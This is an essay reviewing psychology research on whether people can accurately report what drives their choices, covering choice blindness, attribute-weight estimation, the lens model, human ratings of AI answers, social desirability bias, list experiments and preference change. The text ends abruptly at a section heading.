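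Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, December 2025) measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised, to detect those who noticed a swap but played along. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. On eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one for five seconds before they explained their choice. In the second experiment, 23 people did the same with greyscale faces. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second.

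Many of the participants who raised no objection had noticed the swaps. In the first experiment, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures before anyone told them about the manipulation. When the researchers later showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not objected to. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake.

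In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, whether or not they reported the swap. This could mean that people noticed swaps they did not report, but pupils can also react to things a person does not consciously notice. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had found a similar widening in 2023 and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. The samples were also small, with usable recordings from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In the first, only 16 usable recordings came from swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, and the widening was not reliable in those recordings.

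The evidence of covert detection, which Grassi and colleagues call conclusive, is strong for the colour photographs in the first experiment but much weaker for the faces in the second. People later identified only 20 of the 68 face swaps they had not reported, and some of those 20 may have been guesses, since people also wrongly picked out about 9 per cent of the pairs that had not been swapped. The first experiment mainly supports the explanation that people notice swaps but do not report them. The second suggests that many people do fail to notice swapped faces, or quickly forget which one they chose. It is the better guide to the result of Johansson's group, who also used faces, although they used a card trick instead of a computer display. Participants may be more reluctant to accuse a person sitting opposite them than to blame a computer.

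In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested whether trust in the experimenter keeps people from reporting swapped choices. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button. One button read "I chose the other card". Partway through, some students saw a fake error message, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skill. On the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the actor who admitted he lacked the skill reported it, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the confident one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant.

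Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, with 41 students, an actor in the waiting room either praised or disparaged the laboratory. Five of the 20 students who heard it disparaged reported the first swap, while none of the other 21 did. In the other, with 442 people online, a welcome message that made the researchers seem inexperienced made people slightly more likely to report the first swap. Both effects faded as the trials went on.

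Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a faint sense that something is wrong, which they report only when it is strong enough. If the researchers seem unreliable, people need less evidence to blame them rather than themselves. In the second and third experiments, people in the incompetent condition also reported swaps slightly more often when there had been none, which is what a lower threshold for reporting would produce. The results therefore mainly support the explanation that people sense swaps without reporting them. They do not rule out failures to notice, since even the student group that reported the most swaps missed or ignored more than half of them.

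Embarrassment and politeness do not fully explain why people fail to report swaps, because people miss some even when asked to look for them. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces, with eight swaps each. Half of them knew nothing of the swaps and missed 58 per cent. The other half knew there would be swaps and had been asked to catch them, but still missed 24 per cent. In both groups, people who had missed a swap became more likely to choose the swapped face later.

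This is the best evidence that some people do not notice the swap, because participants had been told to report it. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret, because a warning both makes people look more carefully and makes it easier to object. Unwarned participants were less likely to catch the first swap the later it came, perhaps because earlier trials had taught them to trust the screen. A conference paper, *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, proposes a model in which people weigh signs of a mismatch against their trust in what they are shown, and accept the swap when their trust is stronger.

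Preferences also affect whether people object to a swap. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people objected more often when they had been confident of their choice. One participant who had not objected explained that the two photographs were similar, "so I just selected one". Offering some participants better odds in a raffle for choosing well did not make them object more often, but most were already highly motivated. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children chose between brands of chocolate and caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. The children may have cared more about their choices, but they also knew the brands well, which makes a swap easier to notice.

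People seem least likely to object when the choice is between unfamiliar texts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI-written replies in each of 20 trials. In four of each person's trials, Wu then presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice in writing. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent). One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped reply wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

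The 91 per cent does not measure how many people were deceived. When Wu traced each justification to its source, only 42 of the 200 (21 per cent) drew on the swapped reply, while 69 (34.5 per cent) drew on the reply the person had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to trace, and 18 were the objections. The 69 people who described their original choice may have noticed the swap and ignored it, or they may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine participants never objected to a swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, which suggests they had noticed it and not said so.

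Many of the preferences were probably also weak. Participants agreed with earlier judgements of the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Many may not have cared, but Wu's experiment cannot separate indifference from failure to notice, because the page showed only one reply and participants could not compare it with the other.

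## How accurate people are about what drives their choices

The choice-blindness experiments don't show how often people explain their ordinary choices correctly. To measure that, a researcher needs to know what influenced a particular person, which a single choice rarely reveals. But if Anna chooses between many pairs of flats, and the researcher varies their light, distance and size independently, her choices will show how much each feature matters to her. The researcher can then ask Anna how much each one mattered and compare her answer with what her choices showed.

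### Estimating attribute weights

An attribute weight measures how strongly one feature of the options moves a person's choices. In the simplest model, a person values an option by multiplying its score on each feature by the weight of that feature and adding up the results:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is the option's score on one attribute, often on a scale from 0 to 1, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, and *V* is the option's overall value. People do not always pick the option with the higher value, especially when the options are close, so researchers model the probability of a choice:

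Probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × (*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

The number *b* measures how consistently the person's choices follow the values. If *b* is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is large, they almost always take the option with the higher value. A computer then searches for the weights that best account for the person's choices.

The figures in this example are invented.

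| | Light | Short walk to work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight estimated from Anna's choices | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight Anna reports | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the estimated weights, flat A is worth (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.74 and flat B is worth 0.89, so Anna will probably take B. With the weights she reports, A is worth 0.92 and B only 0.77, which wrongly predicts that she will take A. She is right that size hardly matters to her, but she has the other two attributes in the wrong order. The correlation between her reported and estimated weights is still 0.64, so a person can be wrong about what mattered most even when the correlation is fairly high.

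Because the researcher decides how bright each flat is, the weight on light has a causal meaning. Anna would have valued the flat less if it had been darker but otherwise the same. One criticism of the 1977 experiments is that each participant saw only one version of the situation. With this method, each person sees many versions, so a researcher can estimate what influenced that person.

### Judgment research and the lens model

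Psychologists began estimating weights in this way in the 1960s, mostly for judgments that have a right answer. Many used Egon Brunswik's lens model. For example, an employer cannot see how well candidates will do the job and judges them from cues such as test scores and references. To apply the model, a researcher fits one weighted sum of these cues to predict the employer's judgments and another to predict the candidates' actual performance. The more closely the two sets of weights match, the more accurate the employer can be.

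Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the relationship as an equation. Leaving out a usually small term for anything the weighted sums miss, it is:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

*G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. *R*ₑ measures how well the cues predict the true outcome, and *R*ₛ measures how well the judge's own weighted sum predicts the judge's own judgments. Across 259 tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55, with averages of 0.81 for *G*, 0.79 for *R*ₑ and 0.80 for *R*ₛ. The *R*ₛ figure means that people do not apply their own weights consistently. On average, a formula that applied a judge's weights consistently would have been more accurate than the judge (0.64 against 0.55). *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier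 reviews did not correct for flaws such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

A preference has no true outcome to compare it with, so researchers who study self-knowledge replace the outcome half of the lens model with the person's own account of their weights. In the classic studies, many of them by Paul Slovic around 1970, people made a long series of judgments, often more than 100, and then stated how heavily they had weighted each cue. According to *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), the simple statistical methods of the time gave only noisy estimates of how people decided. The studies also assumed that everyone weighs all the features, but many people take shortcuts. A researcher who fits the wrong model to someone's choices may mistake the mismatch with their stated weights for poor self-knowledge.

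### A hundred choices between homes or films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) designed a test that allows for shortcuts. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films that viewers had rated for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. Each participant in that study later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which discouraged them from clicking through.

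For each person, the researchers compared the full weighted sum with three shortcuts: using a single attribute, selecting the attributes that matter and weighting them equally, or noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods in all. The full weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of participants. To check the procedure, the researchers applied it to simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for at least 80 per cent of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

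After the last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. The last column of the table shows how many people were right about all three shortcuts. About 17 per cent would get all three right by guessing.

| Choices | People analysed | Average correlation | Average without single-attribute choosers | Named the right method |
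|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films. These people could score a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, and most could name it. Excluding them lowers the average correlations only slightly, so they do not explain the result. The result also does not depend on people knowing which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers considered only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films. People knew less about their method of choosing than about the weights they gave to attributes, and about two-thirds of those choosing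 homes described their method wrongly in at least one respect.

The researchers then asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the scientists were right about the method, predicting that 36 per cent of people would describe it correctly.

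### The advantage over observers

High accuracy could still come from good guessing, which is why Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with those of outsiders in 1977. Morris and colleagues gave the outsiders much more information. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicking the same option each time, and then reported that person's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

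The choosers still did better than the observers, whose correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers' correlations were higher by 0.17 and 0.25, respectively. Their reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers also named the right method more often, though by a smaller margin.

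These results contradict the strong claim that people know no more about their choices than an attentive stranger. Morris and colleagues cautiously attribute the choosers' advantage to introspection. They concede that choosers might instead be drawing on memories of similar choices or on a personal theory, such as "I would hate a small home". They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. They suggest a stricter test, in which a researcher uses a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and then checks whether they can report the change.

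Until someone runs that test, intention remains a good explanation for much of the advantage. A participant who decides after ten pairs always to take the larger home can remember the decision, whereas an observer has to work it out. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people can have private knowledge of this kind. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against their claim that outsiders explain a person's judgments equally well, but much weaker evidence against their view that people do not observe causes at work.

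### What the experiment could not test

The test made it easier for participants to identify what drove their choices. The researchers listed the nine attributes on the screen, so people did not have to work out what might have influenced them. They also told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. In real life, tenants rarely see homes set out in a table. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an influence when nobody has made it explicit.

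The results also cover only the causes on the list. Participants first described in their own words how they had chosen, and could have named other causes, but the researchers did not analyse those descriptions. In the stocking experiment, shoppers missed the influence of the pairs' position. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side on more than 80 per cent of trials. This stopped position from distorting the estimated weights, but the researchers did not ask the remaining participants whether position had influenced them. The study therefore shows that people can say how they weighed the features they were considering, but not whether they would notice an influence they were not considering.

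The number of choices may also have helped people describe their choices accurately. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making 100 or more choices tires people and pushes them towards rules such as going by one attribute. In their own studies, which needed only 14 or 15 choices, about 8 per cent of people said that a single attribute had more than 70 per cent of the weight. A rule applied dozens of times is easy to describe. But the participants who weighed several attributes were also fairly accurate, so the use of simple rules can explain only part of the result.

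Morris and colleagues argue that their figures are lower bounds, because any flaw in their models would add noise and make people look less accurate than they are. That is reasonable for the choices people made in the experiment, but not for choices between real homes, which people may make differently.

### Weaker matches for food, writing help and AI answers

Other studies that compare reports with choices have found much less self-knowledge. In Farber's undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9 per cent correctly identified the attribute that had influenced their choices most, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing.

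Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI system draft. The emails varied in urgency, in the effort needed to write them, in the importance of the other person and in whether they were routine. Each person made 15 choices and then ranked the four factors. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, but it had almost no correlation with how often people chose an email, while effort had a correlation of about 0.60. A formula with weights taken from people's rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of their choices, compared with 58.9 per cent for equal weights and 61.3 per cent for weights taken from the choices themselves.

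Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong. Effort came close behind urgency in people's rankings, at 2.18, and the formulas differ by less than four percentage points. The correlations also describe the 16 emails across the whole group, so they could hide opposite effects of urgency on different people, as could the averages in the study of the crisis-centre applicant. The effect of urgency may also have depended on the email, since people seemed to want help with urgent routine emails but not urgent unusual ones, though this pattern was not statistically significant. People may still have overestimated the importance of urgency, but the study does not show how many did.

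The largest of these studies, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026), is about how people rate answers from AI systems. It reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. The 1,396 participants in PRISM first said how important seven qualities were to them in an answer, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each, in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 ratings.

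If people know their own priorities, those who care more about a quality should reward it more when they rate answers. Whether they did depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the quality. The researchers first computed it from the text, for instance by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content, or cautious phrases as a sign of safety. People who gave a quality higher priority rewarded these features by an average of only 0.08 rating points more than other people did, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of how factual, safe or creative each model's answers were, the difference was 0.93 points. It disappeared when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

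So people's stated priorities were somewhat related to their ratings, though even 0.93 points is small on a 100-point scale. Length was much more strongly associated with ratings. Among answers to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points, although nobody had asked participants how much length mattered to them. Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative.

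According to the lens model, a reader cannot directly see that an answer is informative and has to infer it from cues, of which length may be one. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for choosing an answer closely matched how well they thought the answer did on the quality in question (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely matched the features of the text (about 0.03 for the corresponding feature and 0.05 for length). A person who says "I chose it because it was informative" may therefore be describing her impression accurately while knowing little about what produced it.

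However, the study did not vary answer length while keeping everything else the same. Longer answers may often have contained more information, in which case the readers were responding to that. The comparison with other people's impressions also has weaknesses, because those impressions describe each model in general rather than the particular answer someone was rating, and models that scored well on one quality tended to score well on the rest.

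### When the measurement is at fault

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, notes that studies of self-insight compare two measurements. The researcher uses a person's choices to estimate how they decide, and the person describes how they decide in whatever form the researcher allows. If the two disagree, the person may lack self-knowledge, but either measurement could also be wrong.

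In Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, participants chose between sets of three options, each with six attributes. After 14 choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each attribute, partly from the whole group's data, and participants stated what percentage of their decision had depended on each one. People who said an attribute mattered more to them tended to be those whose choices depended on it more, with an average correlation across attributes of between 0.48 and 0.51 for homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges. These correlations compare different people on the same attribute, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.80 in the study by Morris and colleagues, which compares different attributes for the same person.

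Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people with perfect self-knowledge, who chose exactly as the real participants' stated weights implied, and estimated their weights in the same way. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was only 0.59 to 0.65 for these simulated people. The real participants' correlation of 0.5 was therefore roughly four-fifths of what the method could have detected, and the difference was statistically significant only for homes. People did make some real errors, since their stated and estimated weights predicted different choices in 14 to 17 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 7 per cent for the simulated people.

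In another of their studies, 239 people repeated the homes task a day or two later. Their stated weights were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two occasions, but the weights estimated from their choices were much less stable, at 0.47. Much of this instability probably arose because participants, like the judges in the lens-model studies, applied their preferences inconsistently.

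A fairer test is how well each set of weights predicts choices that the researchers did not use to estimate it. On this test, asking people for their weights worked almost as well as analysing 14 of their choices. The weights people stated on the first day predicted 81.5 per cent of their second-day choices, and the weights estimated from their first-day choices predicted 83.6 per cent. Guessing would get a third right.

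The poor result for food may have the same explanation. Farber's participants made about a quarter as many choices as those of Morris and colleagues, who had found in simulations that they needed many choices to measure one person's weights over nine attributes. For more than half of the participants, Farber also could not identify any systematic strategy. These people may have had no strategy, and so no stable top attribute to name, or 27 choices may have been too few to reveal their strategy.

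The PRISM analysis had this problem too. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. People seemed to differ consistently in how much they rewarded length, but the researchers' simulations showed that even with consistent differences, about six conversations per person would give unstable estimates. The data can show whether stated priorities and ratings correspond across many people, but not whether a particular participant described herself correctly.

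Measurement error does not explain every mismatch between the reasons people state and the ones inferred from their choices. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes an experiment in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. If the statistics had been the main problem, the doctors should have recognised their stated policies more easily.

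### Conditions for an accurate report

People describe their choices most accurately when they weighed a few features they could see and name, and when the researcher asks about those features soon afterwards. The choices between homes met all these conditions. Accuracy was lower for films, where fewer people relied on a single attribute. Reports are least reliable about causes that people were not considering, such as an object's position, and about whatever shaped their impressions, which may have included length for the AI answers.

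Specific remarks such as "this was too long" can also reveal things about a person's ratings that general ones such as "I value helpful answers" do not. Some PRISM participants mentioned length unprompted in their written feedback, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. Their relative priorities among the seven general qualities did not predict this. However, Chen and colleagues' software detected only about a fifth of such requests, so the finding applies mainly to people who asked explicitly.

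Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants rated their confidence in their stated weights at about 80 out of 100 in every domain, including music, where the correlation between stated and estimated weights was lowest, at 0.39. Morris and colleagues found that people's answers to questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how well they understand their own thoughts did not predict their accuracy, and neither did a test of reasoning ability.

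People may accurately report how they made a choice and still choose something that doesn't suit them. In their music study, Cash and Oppenheimer had people choose one of three songs from a description of features such as tempo and length, and later played them all three. Only 40 per cent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People whose stated weights were closer to their estimated ones were not significantly more likely to have picked their favourite. Among people who missed their favourite, those with closer weights tended to lose less enjoyment, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.22) and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

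## What the act of asking does to the answer

In a study by Morris and colleagues, people who chose between imaginary homes could describe their priorities fairly well, and they had no reason to hide them, since wanting a large kitchen is not embarrassing. Many questions about motives are more sensitive. A voter may know why she rejected a candidate but prefer not to say. The wording of the question may lead her to name something other than the cause. Having to give reasons may even change what she prefers, so that her answer describes a preference the question helped create.

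### Motives that people will admit to

Social desirability bias is the gap between what a person thinks or does and the answer they give when they expect to be judged against a social norm. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) traces it to fear of material penalties such as fines, fear of other people's disapproval, and the wish to think well of oneself. This last motive can distort answers even in an anonymous survey.

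The best evidence comes from studies that check people's answers against records about them. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85 per cent of those that had evaded tax denied it. Across such studies, people who had done something discreditable often denied it, while people who had not done it rarely claimed to have. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce errors in both directions.

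Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only if they have an audience in mind, which may be themselves, and think that this audience could learn their answer, that it favours a particular answer and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for them. Blair and colleagues reviewed 30 years of studies and found that the bias was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and close to zero for questions about prejudice.

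A survey's overall error can be small even when most of the people who did what it asks about deny it. If 10 per cent of businesses evade tax and 85 per cent of those deny it, the survey will find 1.5 per cent evading instead of 10, an error of only 8.5 points.

The sociologist C. Wright Mills went further in his 1940 paper "Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive", treating motives as the words people use to justify their conduct when someone questions it. He argued that each social setting has its own stock of acceptable motives. In one of his examples, a medieval monk writes that he gave food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. Modern readers suspect a sexual motive because their own society readily explains conduct that way. Similarly, Anna might tell a friend that she took her flat for the light and tell her manager that she took it for the short walk to work.

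Mills thought that an acceptable reason can help to cause an action even if something else first prompted it, because people often ask themselves in advance what they could say if challenged and may abandon a plan they could not justify. He supported this with examples and argument rather than tests. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) argues that he set out a programme of research into vocabularies of motive that sociologists had still not carried out.

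### Counting answers without identifying them

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the interviewer knowing that they have. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* illustrates the method with the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group a list of three things that sometimes make people angry, such as a rise in the petrol tax, and asked how many, but not which ones, upset them. The other group heard the same three items and a fourth, a black family moving in next door.

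Because the lists were assigned at random, the first three items should upset the two groups equally often on average. The difference between the groups' average counts therefore estimates the share of people upset by the fourth item. The course notes *Social Desirability Strategies* simulate such a survey. The average count is 1.30 for the short list and 1.64 for the long one, so the estimate is 34 per cent, while the true share is 30 per cent.

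The method protects people's privacy but makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group, and the counts have a standard deviation of about 0.9. The margin of error is then about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. Blair and colleagues conclude that at typical sample sizes a direct question is usually closer to the truth, even if some people lie.

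The results of list experiments can be hard to interpret. In one conducted during the coronavirus pandemic, Munzert and Selb estimated that 28 per cent of people had met friends or acquaintances despite the rules on social distancing, compared with 22 per cent who said so when asked directly. That gap alone would suggest modest concealment, but when people were later asked directly in more permissive words, 47 per cent said yes. The list may have missed many people, or the gentler wording may have prompted some to count meetings they had not considered a breach. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that list experiments can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive.

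Even a perfect list experiment would reveal only what people know about themselves. It would also show only the share of people who hold an attitude or motive, not which people do.

### Neighbours and electricity

People may leave out a motive because it is unflattering or because they are unaware of it, and it is difficult to tell which. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians by telephone. Respondents rated how important four reasons for saving energy were to them, and separately answered questions about related beliefs, such as how often their neighbours tried to save energy. The researchers then correlated each belief with how often respondents said they tried to save energy themselves.

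| Reason | Average stated importance (1 to 4) | Correlation between the related belief and reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 3.41 | .06 |
| Benefiting society | 3.17 | .23 |
| Saving money | 3.07 | .03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | .45 |

Respondents rated other people's behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy, yet their beliefs about what others did had the strongest link with what they did themselves. This link could exist without any influence from neighbours, because people who save energy may assume that others do too. The stated reasons were also somewhat informative. When the researchers held the other factors constant, people who rated the environment or money as more important reported making more effort to save energy.

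Nolan and colleagues tested whether neighbours actually influenced energy use by hanging messages on the doors of 981 homes in San Marcos, California. They randomly assigned each household one kind of message. Some messages appealed to the environment, social responsibility or saving money, and others gave only energy-saving advice. The rest described what local people did, for example that 77 per cent often used fans instead of air conditioning. The researchers read the electricity meters themselves rather than relying on what people said about their energy use.

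During the campaign, households that received the message about their neighbours used 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, about 8 per cent less than the other households' average of 14.17. The difference was no longer statistically significant the following month. When interviewers asked people how much the messages had motivated them, those who had read about their neighbours gave the lowest average rating, 1.76 out of 4, compared with 2.07 for the environmental message.

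Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the survey, though only 46 households with usable meter readings had received the message about neighbours, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The ratings are harder to interpret because each household saw only one kind of message and could not compare it with the others, and the rating for the message about neighbours was not reliably lower than the rating for plain advice. Nolan and colleagues conclude that people fail to detect their neighbours' influence, but some may have noticed it and not wanted to admit to an interviewer on the doorstep that they had copied other people.

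### Questions that people answer as if they were different questions

Before Alabama's special Senate election in 2017, pollsters asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Twenty-nine per cent said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway. They call this response substitution, where people use a question about how their opinion has changed to express their current opinion.

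They tested the idea with little-known politicians. In one case, participants read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, and a colleague's allegation that he had sexually harassed her. When asked whether the allegation changed their support, 87 per cent of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57 per cent of Republicans said it made no difference.

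In a randomised experiment with other participants, only half read about the allegation before everyone rated how likely they were to support Cornish on a seven-point scale. The allegation reduced Republicans' support by 2.01 points but had almost no average effect on Democrats (0.02 points), probably because they had little support to withdraw. The answers about change had wrongly suggested that it affected Democrats more. When Graham and Coppock let another group of Democrats state their level of support first, the share who said that the allegation had put them off fell to 63 per cent.

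Graham and Coppock recommend a counterfactual question instead. People first state their present opinion, then say how they would have answered if they had never learned the information. The difference between the two answers is each person's own estimate of the effect. For Cornish, this method gave a loss of 0.49 points among Democrats and 1.07 among Republicans. The estimates were right about which party's support fell more but wrong about the size of the loss.

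Across ten pieces of information and two parties, answers to the usual question about change had the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons with the randomised estimate, while answers to the counterfactual question did in 3. Errors in size are stronger evidence against the usual question than errors in direction, because several of the true effects were probably so close to zero that their direction was uncertain. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law, 70 per cent of Republicans said it had made them more supportive and none said less, yet the experiment found only a small effect that could have been zero.

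Graham and Coppock treat answers to counterfactual questions as people's beliefs about effects, which can be wrong. In 2024, YouGov repeatedly interviewed the same Americans before and after a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of falsifying business records. About 60 per cent of his existing supporters said the verdict made them much more likely to vote for him. Before the verdict, about 10 per cent of his supporters had said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. But supporters interviewed just after the verdict were about as likely to back him as those interviewed just before it. This was also true of the 10 per cent, who had been less committed to him for months.

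"Why" questions are even more open to interpretation. In "The Art of Asking Why" (1935), the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld pointed out that someone explaining a purchase may mention a friend's recommendation, a feature of the product or a personal need. All three may be true, so two buyers may answer differently simply because they understood the question differently. He advised researchers to ask about each kind of reason separately.

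*Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons* (2014) describes an experiment in Ethiopia that randomly assigned people to choose reasons from a list or to answer in their own words. Those with a list gave more reasons, and more socially undesirable ones. A list may make such reasons easier to admit, but it may also lead people to agree with reasons that had never occurred to them.

### Preferences that change when people explain them

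In "Thinking Too Much" (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked between 1st and 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated subject. The ratings of the students who wrote down their reasons had an average correlation of .11 with the experts' ranking, compared with .55 for the other students.

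Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons think of whatever is easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then adjust their opinion to match. If so, a student's reasons might correctly explain her new rating, but they would not explain the rating she would have given without being asked for reasons. However, the experts' ranking is a questionable standard, because a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake.

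In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and other colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking students how satisfied they were a few weeks after they had chosen a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing tended to pick different posters and were less satisfied with them. This supports the jam result with another product and a better measure, but both experiments were small and came from the same research group.

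Many more studies have examined whether choosing changes preferences. In the classic experiment, which Jack Brehm published in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two of them and rate them all again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists called this "spreading" and attributed it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which people relieve by persuading themselves that they chose well.

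In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen show that spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. They assume only that rankings measure preferences imperfectly and that choices also reveal something about preferences, both of which are plausible. Suppose that 100 people rank 15 items and all put item A 7th and item B 9th. If each person ranked the items many times, each item's average position would match that person's true preference. The invented figures below divide the people into two types, whom Chen and Risen call Jane and John.

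| | 75 people like Jane | 25 people like John | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position of A | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| True position of B | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Item chosen | A | B | |
| Rise of chosen item plus fall of rejected item | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 |

Everyone chooses the item they really prefer, and in the second ranking the items return, on average, to their true positions. The researcher finds 1.5 places of spreading and may conclude that choosing changed people's minds, but their preferences were the same throughout.

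A control group that ranks the items twice without choosing may not solve the problem. Researchers often exclude people like John, who choose the item they ranked lower, because it is unclear how to compare them with people who made no choice. The remaining people are like Jane, whose gap between A and B grows by one place, while the control group still contains both types and its average gap does not change. Chen and Risen also found spreading in experiments where people chose only after both rankings, so the choice could not have caused it.

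Choosing may still change preferences, and Chen and Risen do not deny it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman found that it does, based only on experiments designed to avoid the artefact. The choice-blindness experiments also suggest this, since people's preferences often shifted towards a face they had rejected, though those who accepted a swap may have had weaker preferences to begin with.

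### Why people have fewer children than they want

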